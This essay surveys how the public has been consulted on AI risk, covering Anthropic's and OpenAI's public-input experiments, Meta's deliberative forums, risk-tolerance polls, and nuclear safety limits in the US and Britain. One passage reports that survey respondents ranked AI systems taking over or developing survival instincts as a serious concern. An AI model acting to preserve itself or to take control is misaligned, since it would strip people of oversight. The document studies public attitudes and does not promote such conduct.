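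In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) compared a model trained on principles chosen by the public with one trained on Anthropic's standard principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did equally well on tests of language, math, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. Letting the public choose the principles therefore didn't make the model measurably worse, at least for rules about everyday conversation. The experiment provides much less evidence about rules for pathogens or cyberattacks, where a badly chosen principle could do far more damage.

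*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, because the winning principles govern the model even for users who rejected them. Scoring by group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The objection is weaker for catastrophic risk than for chatbots, because a company can't set the risk of an engineered pandemic separately for each user, as it could with a chatbot's settings.

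The public's list had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It has since replaced that constitution with a much longer one, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which includes several Claude models among its authors. The acknowledgements list Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers who gave feedback, but don't mention a public vote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published online by the *California Law Review*, criticizes the newer document for answering the question of who decides with "Anthropic decides", and argues that such a thorough text makes open questions look settled.

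### What people wanted first

The trial that came closest to addressing catastrophic risk ran for two weeks in June 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project organized it, and OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would join a discussion with participants, consider the results and respond to them. The organizers recruited a sample of 1,000 people that matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, and told them the process would inform decisions at leading AI labs.

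The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the method. Participants used a website called AllOurIdeas to compare pairs of possible endings to a sentence about what they wanted to be sure of in "making AI safe for the public", picking the one they preferred each time. They could also write new endings for others to vote on. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the organizers had 136 statements, 92 of their own and 44 from participants. One person could not reasonably judge all 9,180 possible pairs, so the site pooled everyone's votes and scored each statement by its wins and losses.

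The highest-scoring proposal, with 67, was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how they work, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". Sufficient regulation came second with 66. A proposal to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild" scored lowest, with 20.

Participants wrote all of the top five statements. Citizens.is, a civic-technology site, takes this as evidence that the public expanded an expert agenda instead of just approving it. That is partly right, and the result is a good reason to let people add their own statements. But some of the five were very general, such as the statement that AI should help people and not hurt them, which few voters would reject.

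The organizers sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. Oversight, understanding and governance scored highest, above every specific risk. The organizers concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any particular danger. That may be right, but the format also favors broad statements. A voter who is very worried about engineered pandemics could still prefer a statement about oversight, because oversight would help with pandemics and other risks.

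Among the 11 categories of specific risk, misuse ranked first, the accuracy of AI systems second and "Advanced AI" third. "Advanced AI" covered AI systems taking over or developing survival instincts, and it ranked ahead of jobs and inequality, bias, privacy and copyright. A representative group of Americans was already treating AI takeover as a fairly serious concern in mid-2023, before any company had published a frontier framework.

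The results are less informative about biological weapons, which the organizers put in a misuse category with scams, surveillance, hacking and misinformation. The category's average does not measure how worried people were about biological weapons in particular, and the misuse statements the organizers quote are mostly about violence, hate speech and false information.

It's also hard to infer what limits participants would have wanted. The statement that AI models are dangerous and that governments should regulate them like nuclear weapons scored 35, the third-lowest of all 136 statements. Voters may have thought the comparison was exaggerated, or they may have agreed with it but cared more about the alternatives. Because pairwise votes measure priority, they don't show whether people opposed a low-scoring statement or how much they would give up for a high-scoring one.

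Before the vote, the organizers removed statements they couldn't act on, such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." This was reasonable for an exercise meant to find risks that researchers could build tests for. But it excluded the strictest view of acceptable risk, even though a developer has to decide whether to go ahead at all when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

Six participants later met OpenAI at a roundtable. The organizers had contacted the first few people who expressed interest and checked that they were serious, so the six weren't representative. One compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to find their own way, and admitted to "falling into that same trap". Another, who had no special training, worried that AI would come to make every decision better than people do, and that governments would rely on it until people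 lost control over their lives. This is a slower version of the loss of control that frontier frameworks cover.

The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies monitor the effects of their models after release, test for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use the models, explain the technology better, and create forums for public input that are tied to actual decisions. None of these six recommendations was about when to withhold a model.

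In its reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. Otherwise it mostly listed work already under way and expressed a general commitment to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. It didn't accept or reject the recommendations one by one, and it named no change to a model, test or policy. As a committed audience, OpenAI had promised only to listen and respond, and it did so.

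### Proposals OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI then funded ten outside teams across 12 countries to run experiments through its Democratic Inputs to AI program, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* quotes OpenAI describing these efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation. The teams' difficulties included frequent shifts in public opinion, bias in who took part, and disagreements on polarizing issues that were hard to combine into one answer.

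OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company applied public input that year to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The exercise is the best available example of what NIST calls adjudicated feedback, because OpenAI published both the process and some of the proposals it rejected.

1. Collection. Participants from 19 countries, about a third of them living in the US, looked at between five and 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. Everyone had to be able to read English.
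2. Comparison. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time on average. The gaps were mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.
3. Proposals. Researchers, and separately an AI model, turned the disagreements into suggested changes to the Model Spec.
4. Adjudication. OpenAI staff weighed each suggestion against safety policy, practical limits and changes already in progress.
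5. Decision. OpenAI adopted some suggestions, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The 80% figure probably overstates how well the public's views matched the document. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and the model's rankings may have agreed with participants' partly because of that training. OpenAI acknowledges this influence.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces some of OpenAI's decisions, including one to adopt a clearer rule on political content. The old text allowed "general" persuasive content, and the new text specifies that a model may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party. The model still may not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them.

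OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that would have made its models more permissive. Many participants wanted models to produce political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale, individualized political targeting. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its earlier intentions but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

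The first refusal matters most for catastrophic risk, because large-scale manipulation is one of the four risks in the EU's code of practice. The participants wanted looser rules on manipulation than the company did, which suggests that public input would not always make developers more cautious.

However, participants judged one conversation at a time. OpenAI notes that the study wasn't designed to make them consider wider social effects, such as what happens when a model writes tailored messages for millions of voters. A person can reasonably find one tailored message harmless and still object to ten million of them, so the result is weak evidence of what people would decide if asked directly about the large-scale risk.

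This was considerably better adjudication than the 2023 reply. OpenAI gave reasons for refusing popular proposals, which no NIST clause clearly calls for. But the company didn't show participants its final wording to check that it had understood them, and they had no way to appeal.

OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in its hierarchy of instructions, especially at the platform level, where its rules override those of developers and users. A rule such as a ban on helping someone make a pathogen belongs near the top, so the public had the least influence over rules where a mistake would do the most harm. That may well be sensible when people give quick rankings without hearing any evidence, but it limits how much can be learned from the trial about public input on dangerous capabilities.

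*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), used the same participants' views on what a good answer should contain. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. To score an answer, the researchers multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it, then added up the results for the criteria the answer met. An average rating of 8 is therefore worth 8 points if one person rated the criterion and 16 points if sixteen people did.

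The researchers tested these scores on 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. People preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI released the criteria as a dataset and stressed that they represent the participants' views, not its own. Researchers can use the dataset to measure how far a model departs from what people want, but OpenAI did not commit to closing the gap.

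The twelve Model Spec principles behind the requests covered topics including fairness, empathy, objectivity and political manipulation. One of them, "Stay in bounds", is broad enough to cover dangerous information, but none mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

### Weekend forums at Meta

Meta's Community Forums are the best evidence that ordinary people can deliberate about AI, because they use Deliberative Polling, a method from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question a panel of experts, and then answer the survey again.

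For the October 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in four countries that Meta had chosen. About a third were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of them and kept the rest as a control group that only answered surveys. The 1,545 people who took part spent a weekend considering 38 proposals, such as whether chatbots should remember past conversations and whether people should be able to use chatbots for romantic relationships.

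*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that participants' views changed in ways that suggest they were listening. Agreement with the true statement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the US, but by less than four in Brazil and Germany. Differences between chatbot users and non-users generally narrowed. Participants in every country rated the event at least eight out of ten.

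The researchers describe the weighted results as generalizable to each country's population. That seems a bit strong, since fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed took part, and weighting for traits such as age, gender and education can't correct for people's interest in AI.

Participants also became more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the US and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. A company that sells AI could have influenced the briefing, although an advisory committee vetted the materials, which gives some protection against this. Comparison with the control group can show that the event changed people's minds, but not whether the briefing was balanced.

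The effect on Meta's products is harder to establish. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the forum helped shape "some of the most foundational choices" in the design of the company's generative AI products. Meta's general overview of the program gives a more concrete but less relevant example, a tool called mute assist that automatically detects speech in virtual worlds. It came out of a 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse.

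After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also planned calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what Meta had done, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Reporting back would make participation washing easier to detect, provided Meta also told participants which of their suggestions it had rejected.

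The November 2025 forum brought together Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Outside groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing materials. Participants liked AI agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* calls "high-stakes applications". They became more open to these uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. The lab planned another forum on AI agents for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

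### The questions companies left out

None of these trials dealt with a capability threshold or a decision about whether to release a model. Some touched on safeguards, but only for products in ordinary use. Participants in the 2025 forum discussed approval steps for AI agents, OpenAI's participants gave views relevant to its rule against political manipulation, and the Americans who voted in 2023 ranked controls on violent content highly. Nobody asked participants whether a company's protections against an engineered pandemic were good enough, or what chance of failure they would accept.

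The companies and their partners chose the questions, which probably explains the pattern better than any limit on what lay people can discuss. Meta looks for topics that are important to society, involve hard trade-offs, and affect a whole area of governance rather than just one product. The acceptable level of catastrophic risk meets all three criteria. Meta, Microsoft and Cohere have frontier frameworks, so they could have put a question from one of those frameworks to the 503 people they had already assembled.

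Companies may also have had innocent reasons for asking about chatbot manners. They can use the answers right away, and most people have some experience to draw on. About 60% of participants in Meta's 2023 forum had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. None would have had comparable experience of a model helping somebody grow a virus, and some of the evidence on that would be too dangerous to put in a briefing pack. So the public's success with questions about chatbots doesn't guarantee that it would do as well with questions about pathogens, but it does weaken the claim that the public can't handle technical material at all.

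The choice of question matters even when the process is otherwise fair. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control of AI depends on who takes part at which stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. Meta's forums do fairly well on who takes part, but in all of the trials the company running the trial controlled which decisions were open and how the input was used. Funding is another reason for caution, because, as *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) points out, large technology companies accused of undermining democracy have funded many of the projects on how AI could improve it.

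No company connected a trial to a high-stakes decision, so the trials can't show whether public input would change one. Their effect on smaller decisions has been modest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, finds clear evidence that major AI companies have explored democratic methods, but says the results "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted". That's a little too harsh given the disability principle and the change to the Model Spec, though both were minor.

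*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) is more hopeful and treats Anthropic's experiment and Meta's forums as first steps. It argues that democratic processes are most valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole, and by that standard the companies have started with the decisions where public input matters least.

Public views may have come closer to influencing work on catastrophic risk through governments. The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series that asks people in many countries about AI. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that partners including Meta, Cohere and the UK and US AI safety institutes used the findings to question their assumptions and "shape evaluation agendas". If so, the public has had some influence on what government testers look for. However, this is the organizer's own account, and helping to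 choose the tests gives the public much less influence than deciding which results should stop a release.

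## Surveys of what risks people will accept

In a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll, 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction to allow time for safeguards. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) cites the poll to dispute OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin thinks the vast majority of people wouldn't make that trade. The poll is weak support for this view because a person can want regulation and a pause and still accept some risk afterwards. Very few surveys have asked people how much risk they would accept.

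The 63% figure is also hard to interpret because it combines AI development with data centers, which many people dislike for local reasons. In a CNBC poll from October 2026, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 63% of voters didn't want an AI data center nearby and 13% supported one. Among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, but nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. MAGA supporters may be unusual, but their answers show that opposing a data center is different from wanting a pause.

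### Polls that mention a cost

Other polls have also found that most Americans want more caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% said "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half thought the same of promoting innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March. Asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% said too little and 8% too much.

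These questions let people ask for safety without giving anything up. A few polls mention a cost:

- In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
- In a Quinnipiac University poll that Austin cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".
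- For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 1,007 likely voters answered questions on 10 and 11 June, most of which paired each policy with the strongest objection to it. Voters chose mandatory safety standards whenever these were an option, as the AI Policy Institute reports. The institute is an advocacy group and drew its sample from online panels that people had opted into.

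People therefore still seem to support caution when a question mentions its downside, but the questions describe that downside vaguely. "Slows down" could mean a month or a decade, and none of these three questions included a probability of disaster.

### Asking for a number

The most direct evidence on what risks the public would accept is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Ninety-four percent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

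The last two answers don't fit together very well. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at one in 30 million. A 1% risk is 300,000 times higher, yet up to half of the sample might take it if the benefits were large enough. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a flight offers much smaller benefits and its risk isn't directly comparable to a one-off risk to everybody. But many of the 94% probably didn't have a number in mind. They may just have meant that AI should have strict rules and independent inspectors, as airlines do.

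Even experts could read "aviation safety" in several ways. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites a US design standard under which failures that prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. That standard limits one type of failure, whereas Noetel's figure is a passenger's overall risk of death.

The 4,000 in Noetel's title appears to be a ratio of expected deaths. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, or roughly five full Dreamliners a day. The comparison sensibly takes the acceptable level of risk from the public and the likelihood from forecasters. But it depends on forecasts that range from 2% to 12% by 2100, and it assumes that people who asked for aviation standards meant aviation's death rate.

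Another survey, for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), asked respondents both how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much risk of one they found acceptable. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 US national security experts responded. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they found acceptable. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) defines a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths and describes the acceptable level as the threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Forty percent of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050.

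The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, supported this survey. Experts who agree to answer questions about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Still, pollsters could ask the public the same two questions.

### Do experts and the public disagree about likelihood or acceptability?

People who want more caution than AI developers do may think harm is more likely, or they may be less willing to accept it. Only the first disagreement is about facts that better evidence could settle.

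The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. All three groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, but the public's figure was 35%. On this evidence, the public's wish for caution doesn't come from overestimating the likelihood of harm.

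An older study found the opposite. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes an October 2023 survey in which US voters and AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks from advanced AI. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more severe than the experts did, and wanted slower development. Experts may have become more worried since then, or the difference may come from the method, because rating 18 risks one after another is quite different from forecasting a single event.

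Experts and the public differ on how likely the risks are, but which group gives the higher estimate depends on the study. These surveys don't show whether the two groups also differ on how much risk is acceptable, because none asked both what probability of catastrophe they would tolerate. The national security experts' answers suggest that the gap may be smaller than people assume.

The two kinds of answer can be roughly compared. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. If the two groups had a similar catastrophe in mind, the median expert expects more risk than the 1% that half of the Australians refused even for enormous benefits.

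### Dread, novelty and control

According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr saw risk analysis as partly scientific and partly a question of public values. In 1969 Starr estimated from accident statistics that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from dangers that others impose on them.

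In a 1978 study, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on their risks and benefits and on nine qualities such as dread, novelty and how far people could control the danger. This became known as the psychometric approach because it uses rating scales and statistics to measure attitudes. Slovic later grouped the qualities into two main factors. Dread covers dangers that are catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary, and unfamiliarity covers dangers that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood by science.

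Nuclear power showed the difference between lay and expert judgment most clearly. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the lay participants thought it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They worried about a rare disaster, whereas the experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths. An AI catastrophe has nearly all the features that made nuclear power seem risky, so people would probably want a stricter limit on its risk than expected deaths alone would suggest.

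Scholars disagree about whether regulators should respect such judgments. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers many of them mistakes. He describes probability neglect, in which people frightened of an outcome pay little attention to how unlikely it is. A government that follows their fears may spend heavily on a tiny danger and neglect a larger one. Slovic argues that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that includes legitimate concerns such as whether the people exposed agreed to the danger.

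Both are partly right, because the qualities on the list differ in kind. Control and consent are mostly matters of value, and a death count can't show that people are wrong to care about them. Novelty is partly evidence, since risk estimates for a new technology are less reliable and the true risk could be much higher. Dread is harder to classify. People may reasonably think that 10,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 10,000 separate deaths, because a single disaster can destroy a whole town. But if they give the same answer for a 1% risk and a one-in-a-million risk, they are probably ignoring the odds.

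### How reliable the answers are

Small changes in a question can greatly change the result. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March 2026, 26% had a favorable view of AI and 46% a negative one (The Washington Times, 2026). In July, the polling firm HarrisX found 56% favorable and 36% unfavorable among 2,011 registered voters (Barrab, 2026). Opinion may have shifted in between, but the answer options probably matter too, because 28% of NBC's respondents expressed neither view, compared with 8% of HarrisX's. In Australia, the philanthropic organization Minderoo (2026) found that most people preferred "balanced" regulation, but when they had to choose between minimal and strict rules, 69% chose strict ones.

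Surveys are less reliable when they ask about very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, but about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they gave odds of "1 in X". A company that based its risk tolerance on answers like these could justify very different limits by choosing the format.

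Experts are also inconsistent, though less so. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers gave a median of 5% for the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Others were asked only about this happening because humans couldn't control AI systems, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one.

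Many people also seem to form their opinions when the pollster asks. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century without giving them a list, and estimated that only 9% of the public would mention AI. When the polling firm Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 Australians directly in October 2025 whether AI presented a risk of human extinction within two decades, 25% said it did. The surveys differ in country and date, but naming AI in the question probably explains some of the gap.

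Such views can also change in an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% at an event at Harvard. The 89 respondents had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than average, so the size of the change doesn't apply to the general public. But a company that polled people just after a frightening news story could get a different answer from one that polled them a month earlier.

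Finally, each of these polls covers a single wealthy country, but a pandemic would cross borders. Americans are about 4% of the world's population and Australians about 0.3%. Attitudes differ even among rich countries. Spanish participants in Meta's 2023 forum, for example, were more positive about AI than American ones. The tradeoffs also differ between countries. Fox's question about staying ahead of China makes sense to an American voter, but someone in Nigeria might care more about access to new medicines.

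### What a company could learn from a survey

A better survey could still help a company set its risk tolerance. Suppose the company polled 12,000 people in 20 countries about a model that would speed up medical research but might help somebody kill 10 million people. A third would be told that the chance of this was 1 in 100 per year, a third 1 in 10,000, and a third 1 in a million. If about the same share of each group accepted the risk, the company would know that people were ignoring the probability and expressing a general attitude to AI.

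Suppose instead that 30%, 55% and 80% accepted the risk. The company would have good evidence that most people reject a chance of 1 in 100. It would still have to decide whether 55% support is enough for 1 in 10,000, since the other 45% would be exposed to the same danger. It would also have to work out its own share of the limit, because respondents may have meant the total risk from all developers. It would need specialists to estimate the model's actual risk, which a poll can't measure.

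A survey also could not give the company permission to impose the risk, because the respondents speak only for themselves and have no way to hold the company to the limit. But repeating the same survey questions every year would be a fairly cheap way to notice changes in society's tolerance for risk. The Frontier Model Forum accepts such changes as a reason to update thresholds.

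## How the public took part in decisions on other hazardous technologies

People outside government and industry have taken part in decisions about nuclear power, genetic engineering and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), but their influence has varied a lot. Specialists chose nearly all the numbers used in nuclear safety, though public inquiries in Britain led the regulator to publish its limits and then tighten one of them. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a board of residents recommended letting genetic research go ahead with extra safeguards, and the city agreed. In Sweden, objectors stopped a balloon test for Harvard's geoengineering research. These cases are better evidence on public participation in decisions about catastrophic risk than AI companies' trials of it, because the participants faced real decisions about whether hazardous work should proceed.

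### A safety goal for American reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define it. Regulators relied on cautious engineering and didn't quantify the remaining danger. Nobody had a good way to calculate how likely a reactor accident was until a 1975 study supplied a method. After a serious reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to explain its philosophy on how safe reactors should be.

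The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, describes how the agency arrived at an answer:

1. Expert proposal. In October 1980, the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of specialists, proposed trial limits on risk.
2. Workshops. The agency held two in 1981, in Palo Alto and Harpers Ferry, with people from industry, universities and public interest groups.
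3. Public comment. In February 1982 it published a draft with numbers in it and invited comments.
4. Trial. It revised the draft in 1983 and tested it for two years. During that time, nobody could use the goals in licensing or argue about them in the agency's hearings.
5. Final policy. The agency adopted the goals in August 1986.

The organizers of the Palo Alto workshop hired a group of participants as consultants, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record. That made the workshop closer to expert review than to public consultation, although the public interest groups may have raised points that engineers wouldn't have.

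Under the final policy, people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives make these goals more specific. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

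If other accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 Americans each year, a reactor should add at most a tenth of a percent of that, or 5 in 10 million, to a neighbor's annual risk of death. In a town of 2,000 people next to the plant, that would mean one expected death every 1,000 years. The agency thought the ratio was low enough that people living nearby would have "no special concern" about the plant, a prediction about people's feelings that engineers could not calculate.

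It's hard to find much that the public changed. The 0.1% ratio was already in the 1982 draft and survived both revisions. The agency made its 1983 changes after comments from its advisory committee, industry and the public, and the history doesn't separate their effects. One of those changes probably loosened the draft, which had called for weighing the costs and benefits of further improvements even at plants that met the numerical guidelines. The revision mostly limited this to plants that didn't meet them.

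Specialists prompted the clearest later change. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which would make a plant look safer because people far away face less danger. A staff group and the advisory committee preferred ten miles, and the agency agreed. On this evidence, the public commented on a number that experts had chosen, and it stayed the same. The history comes from the advisory committee's own office, so it may give too little credit to everyone else.

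The advisory committee had described setting the limits as a mainly social and political task. It also wanted many early deaths in a single accident to count as worse than the same number spread over many accidents, using a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. If this is an exponent, as such coefficients usually are, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. The numerical objectives in the final policy contain no such adjustment, even though many people do seem to consider a single large accident worse.

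Frontier AI developers could copy the process fairly easily by publishing a draft limit with a comparison people can understand, taking comments, trying the limit for a fixed period and then revising it. They would first have to state the limit as a number, and SaferAI found no developer that expressed its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity.

The goal doesn't transfer well to AI because it limits the risk to each neighbor, not the total number of deaths. If a company applied the limit of 5 in 10 million to everyone on Earth, it would allow about 4,000 expected deaths a year. It would also allow a one-in-two-million chance each year of killing everyone, which many people would consider much worse.

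The 1983 policy also left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material, because the agency saw no basis for measuring those risks. It intended to keep them very low by other means. Several of the main catastrophic risks from AI, such as engineered pathogens and cyberattacks, involve deliberate misuse, so they resemble the nuclear risks that the policy left out.

### Limits on tolerable risk in Britain

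The British process also took a long time, but it gave the public a more visible role. *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (Layfield, 1987) reports on hearings held from 11 January 1983 to 7 March 1985 about a proposed reactor on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, concluded that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people didn't have enough information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

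The result was the Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). The regulator acknowledged that until then people had tended to treat the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. It wrote the document in the belief that experts shouldn't make the final judgments about tolerable risk alone, because those judgments also belong to the people exposed to the danger.

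By late July 1988, only 24 organizations and individuals had responded to the invitation to comment, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. The regulator published all the comments that November.

A second public inquiry, into a new reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, had more effect. Michael Barnes, who led it, examined the document closely and wanted the annual risk of death for any member of the public to be no higher than 1 in 100,000. The regulator kept its general maximum of 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. It rejected another suggestion, an average limit of 1 in 5,000 for workers, because the average would depend on which workers an operator counted.

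| Annual risk of death | How the British regulator used it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a substantial group of workers should tolerate |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should tolerate from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable, with no need for costly improvements as long as precautions continue |

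The Health and Safety Executive distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and they accept it when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. If a risk is tolerable but not yet acceptable, the operator has to keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. A frontier developer could adopt this structure even with rough risk estimates, and it seems better suited to an uncertain technology than a single threshold between safe and unsafe.

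The regulator based its numbers on existing risks, without asking people. It started from the risk of death that workers in dangerous jobs already faced, about 1 in 1,000 a year, and divided it by ten to get a maximum for the public. It then pointed out that this maximum matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The method assumes that people have agreed to the risks they live with, which is doubtful for a miner with few other job options.

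The tighter benchmark probably didn't force many changes in reactor design either. The regulator described it as broadly achievable for a new station and estimated that most people living near a plant faced a risk of around 1 in 1 million. The inquiries mainly got the limits published and opened them to challenge. That was still a considerable change, and the regulator later extended the approach to all workplace hazards, according to the Health and Safety Executive's later account of how it makes decisions.

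The British benchmark of 1 in 100,000 is 20 times higher than the American figure of 5 in 10 million. Part of the gap arises because the American figure covers only prompt deaths from accidents, while the British one also includes cancer and normal operation. A comparison based on cancer gives a smaller difference. The British regulator put the average annual risk of fatal cancer at 1 in 300, and 0.1% of that is 1 in 300,000, or about a third of the British benchmark. The two democracies therefore set limits for the same technology that differed by at least a factor of three, as one would expect if the choice was partly about values.

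In 1988 the British nuclear regulator suggested a limit of one considerable accident every 10,000 years for a whole program of modern reactors. In its 1992 revision it dropped this in favor of a limit for each plant, because nobody knew what risks future designs would carry and competing utilities might propose them one at a time. Similarly, when competing AI developers each set their own limits, no limit covers their combined risk, and the British case suggests that even a national regulator may struggle to fix this.

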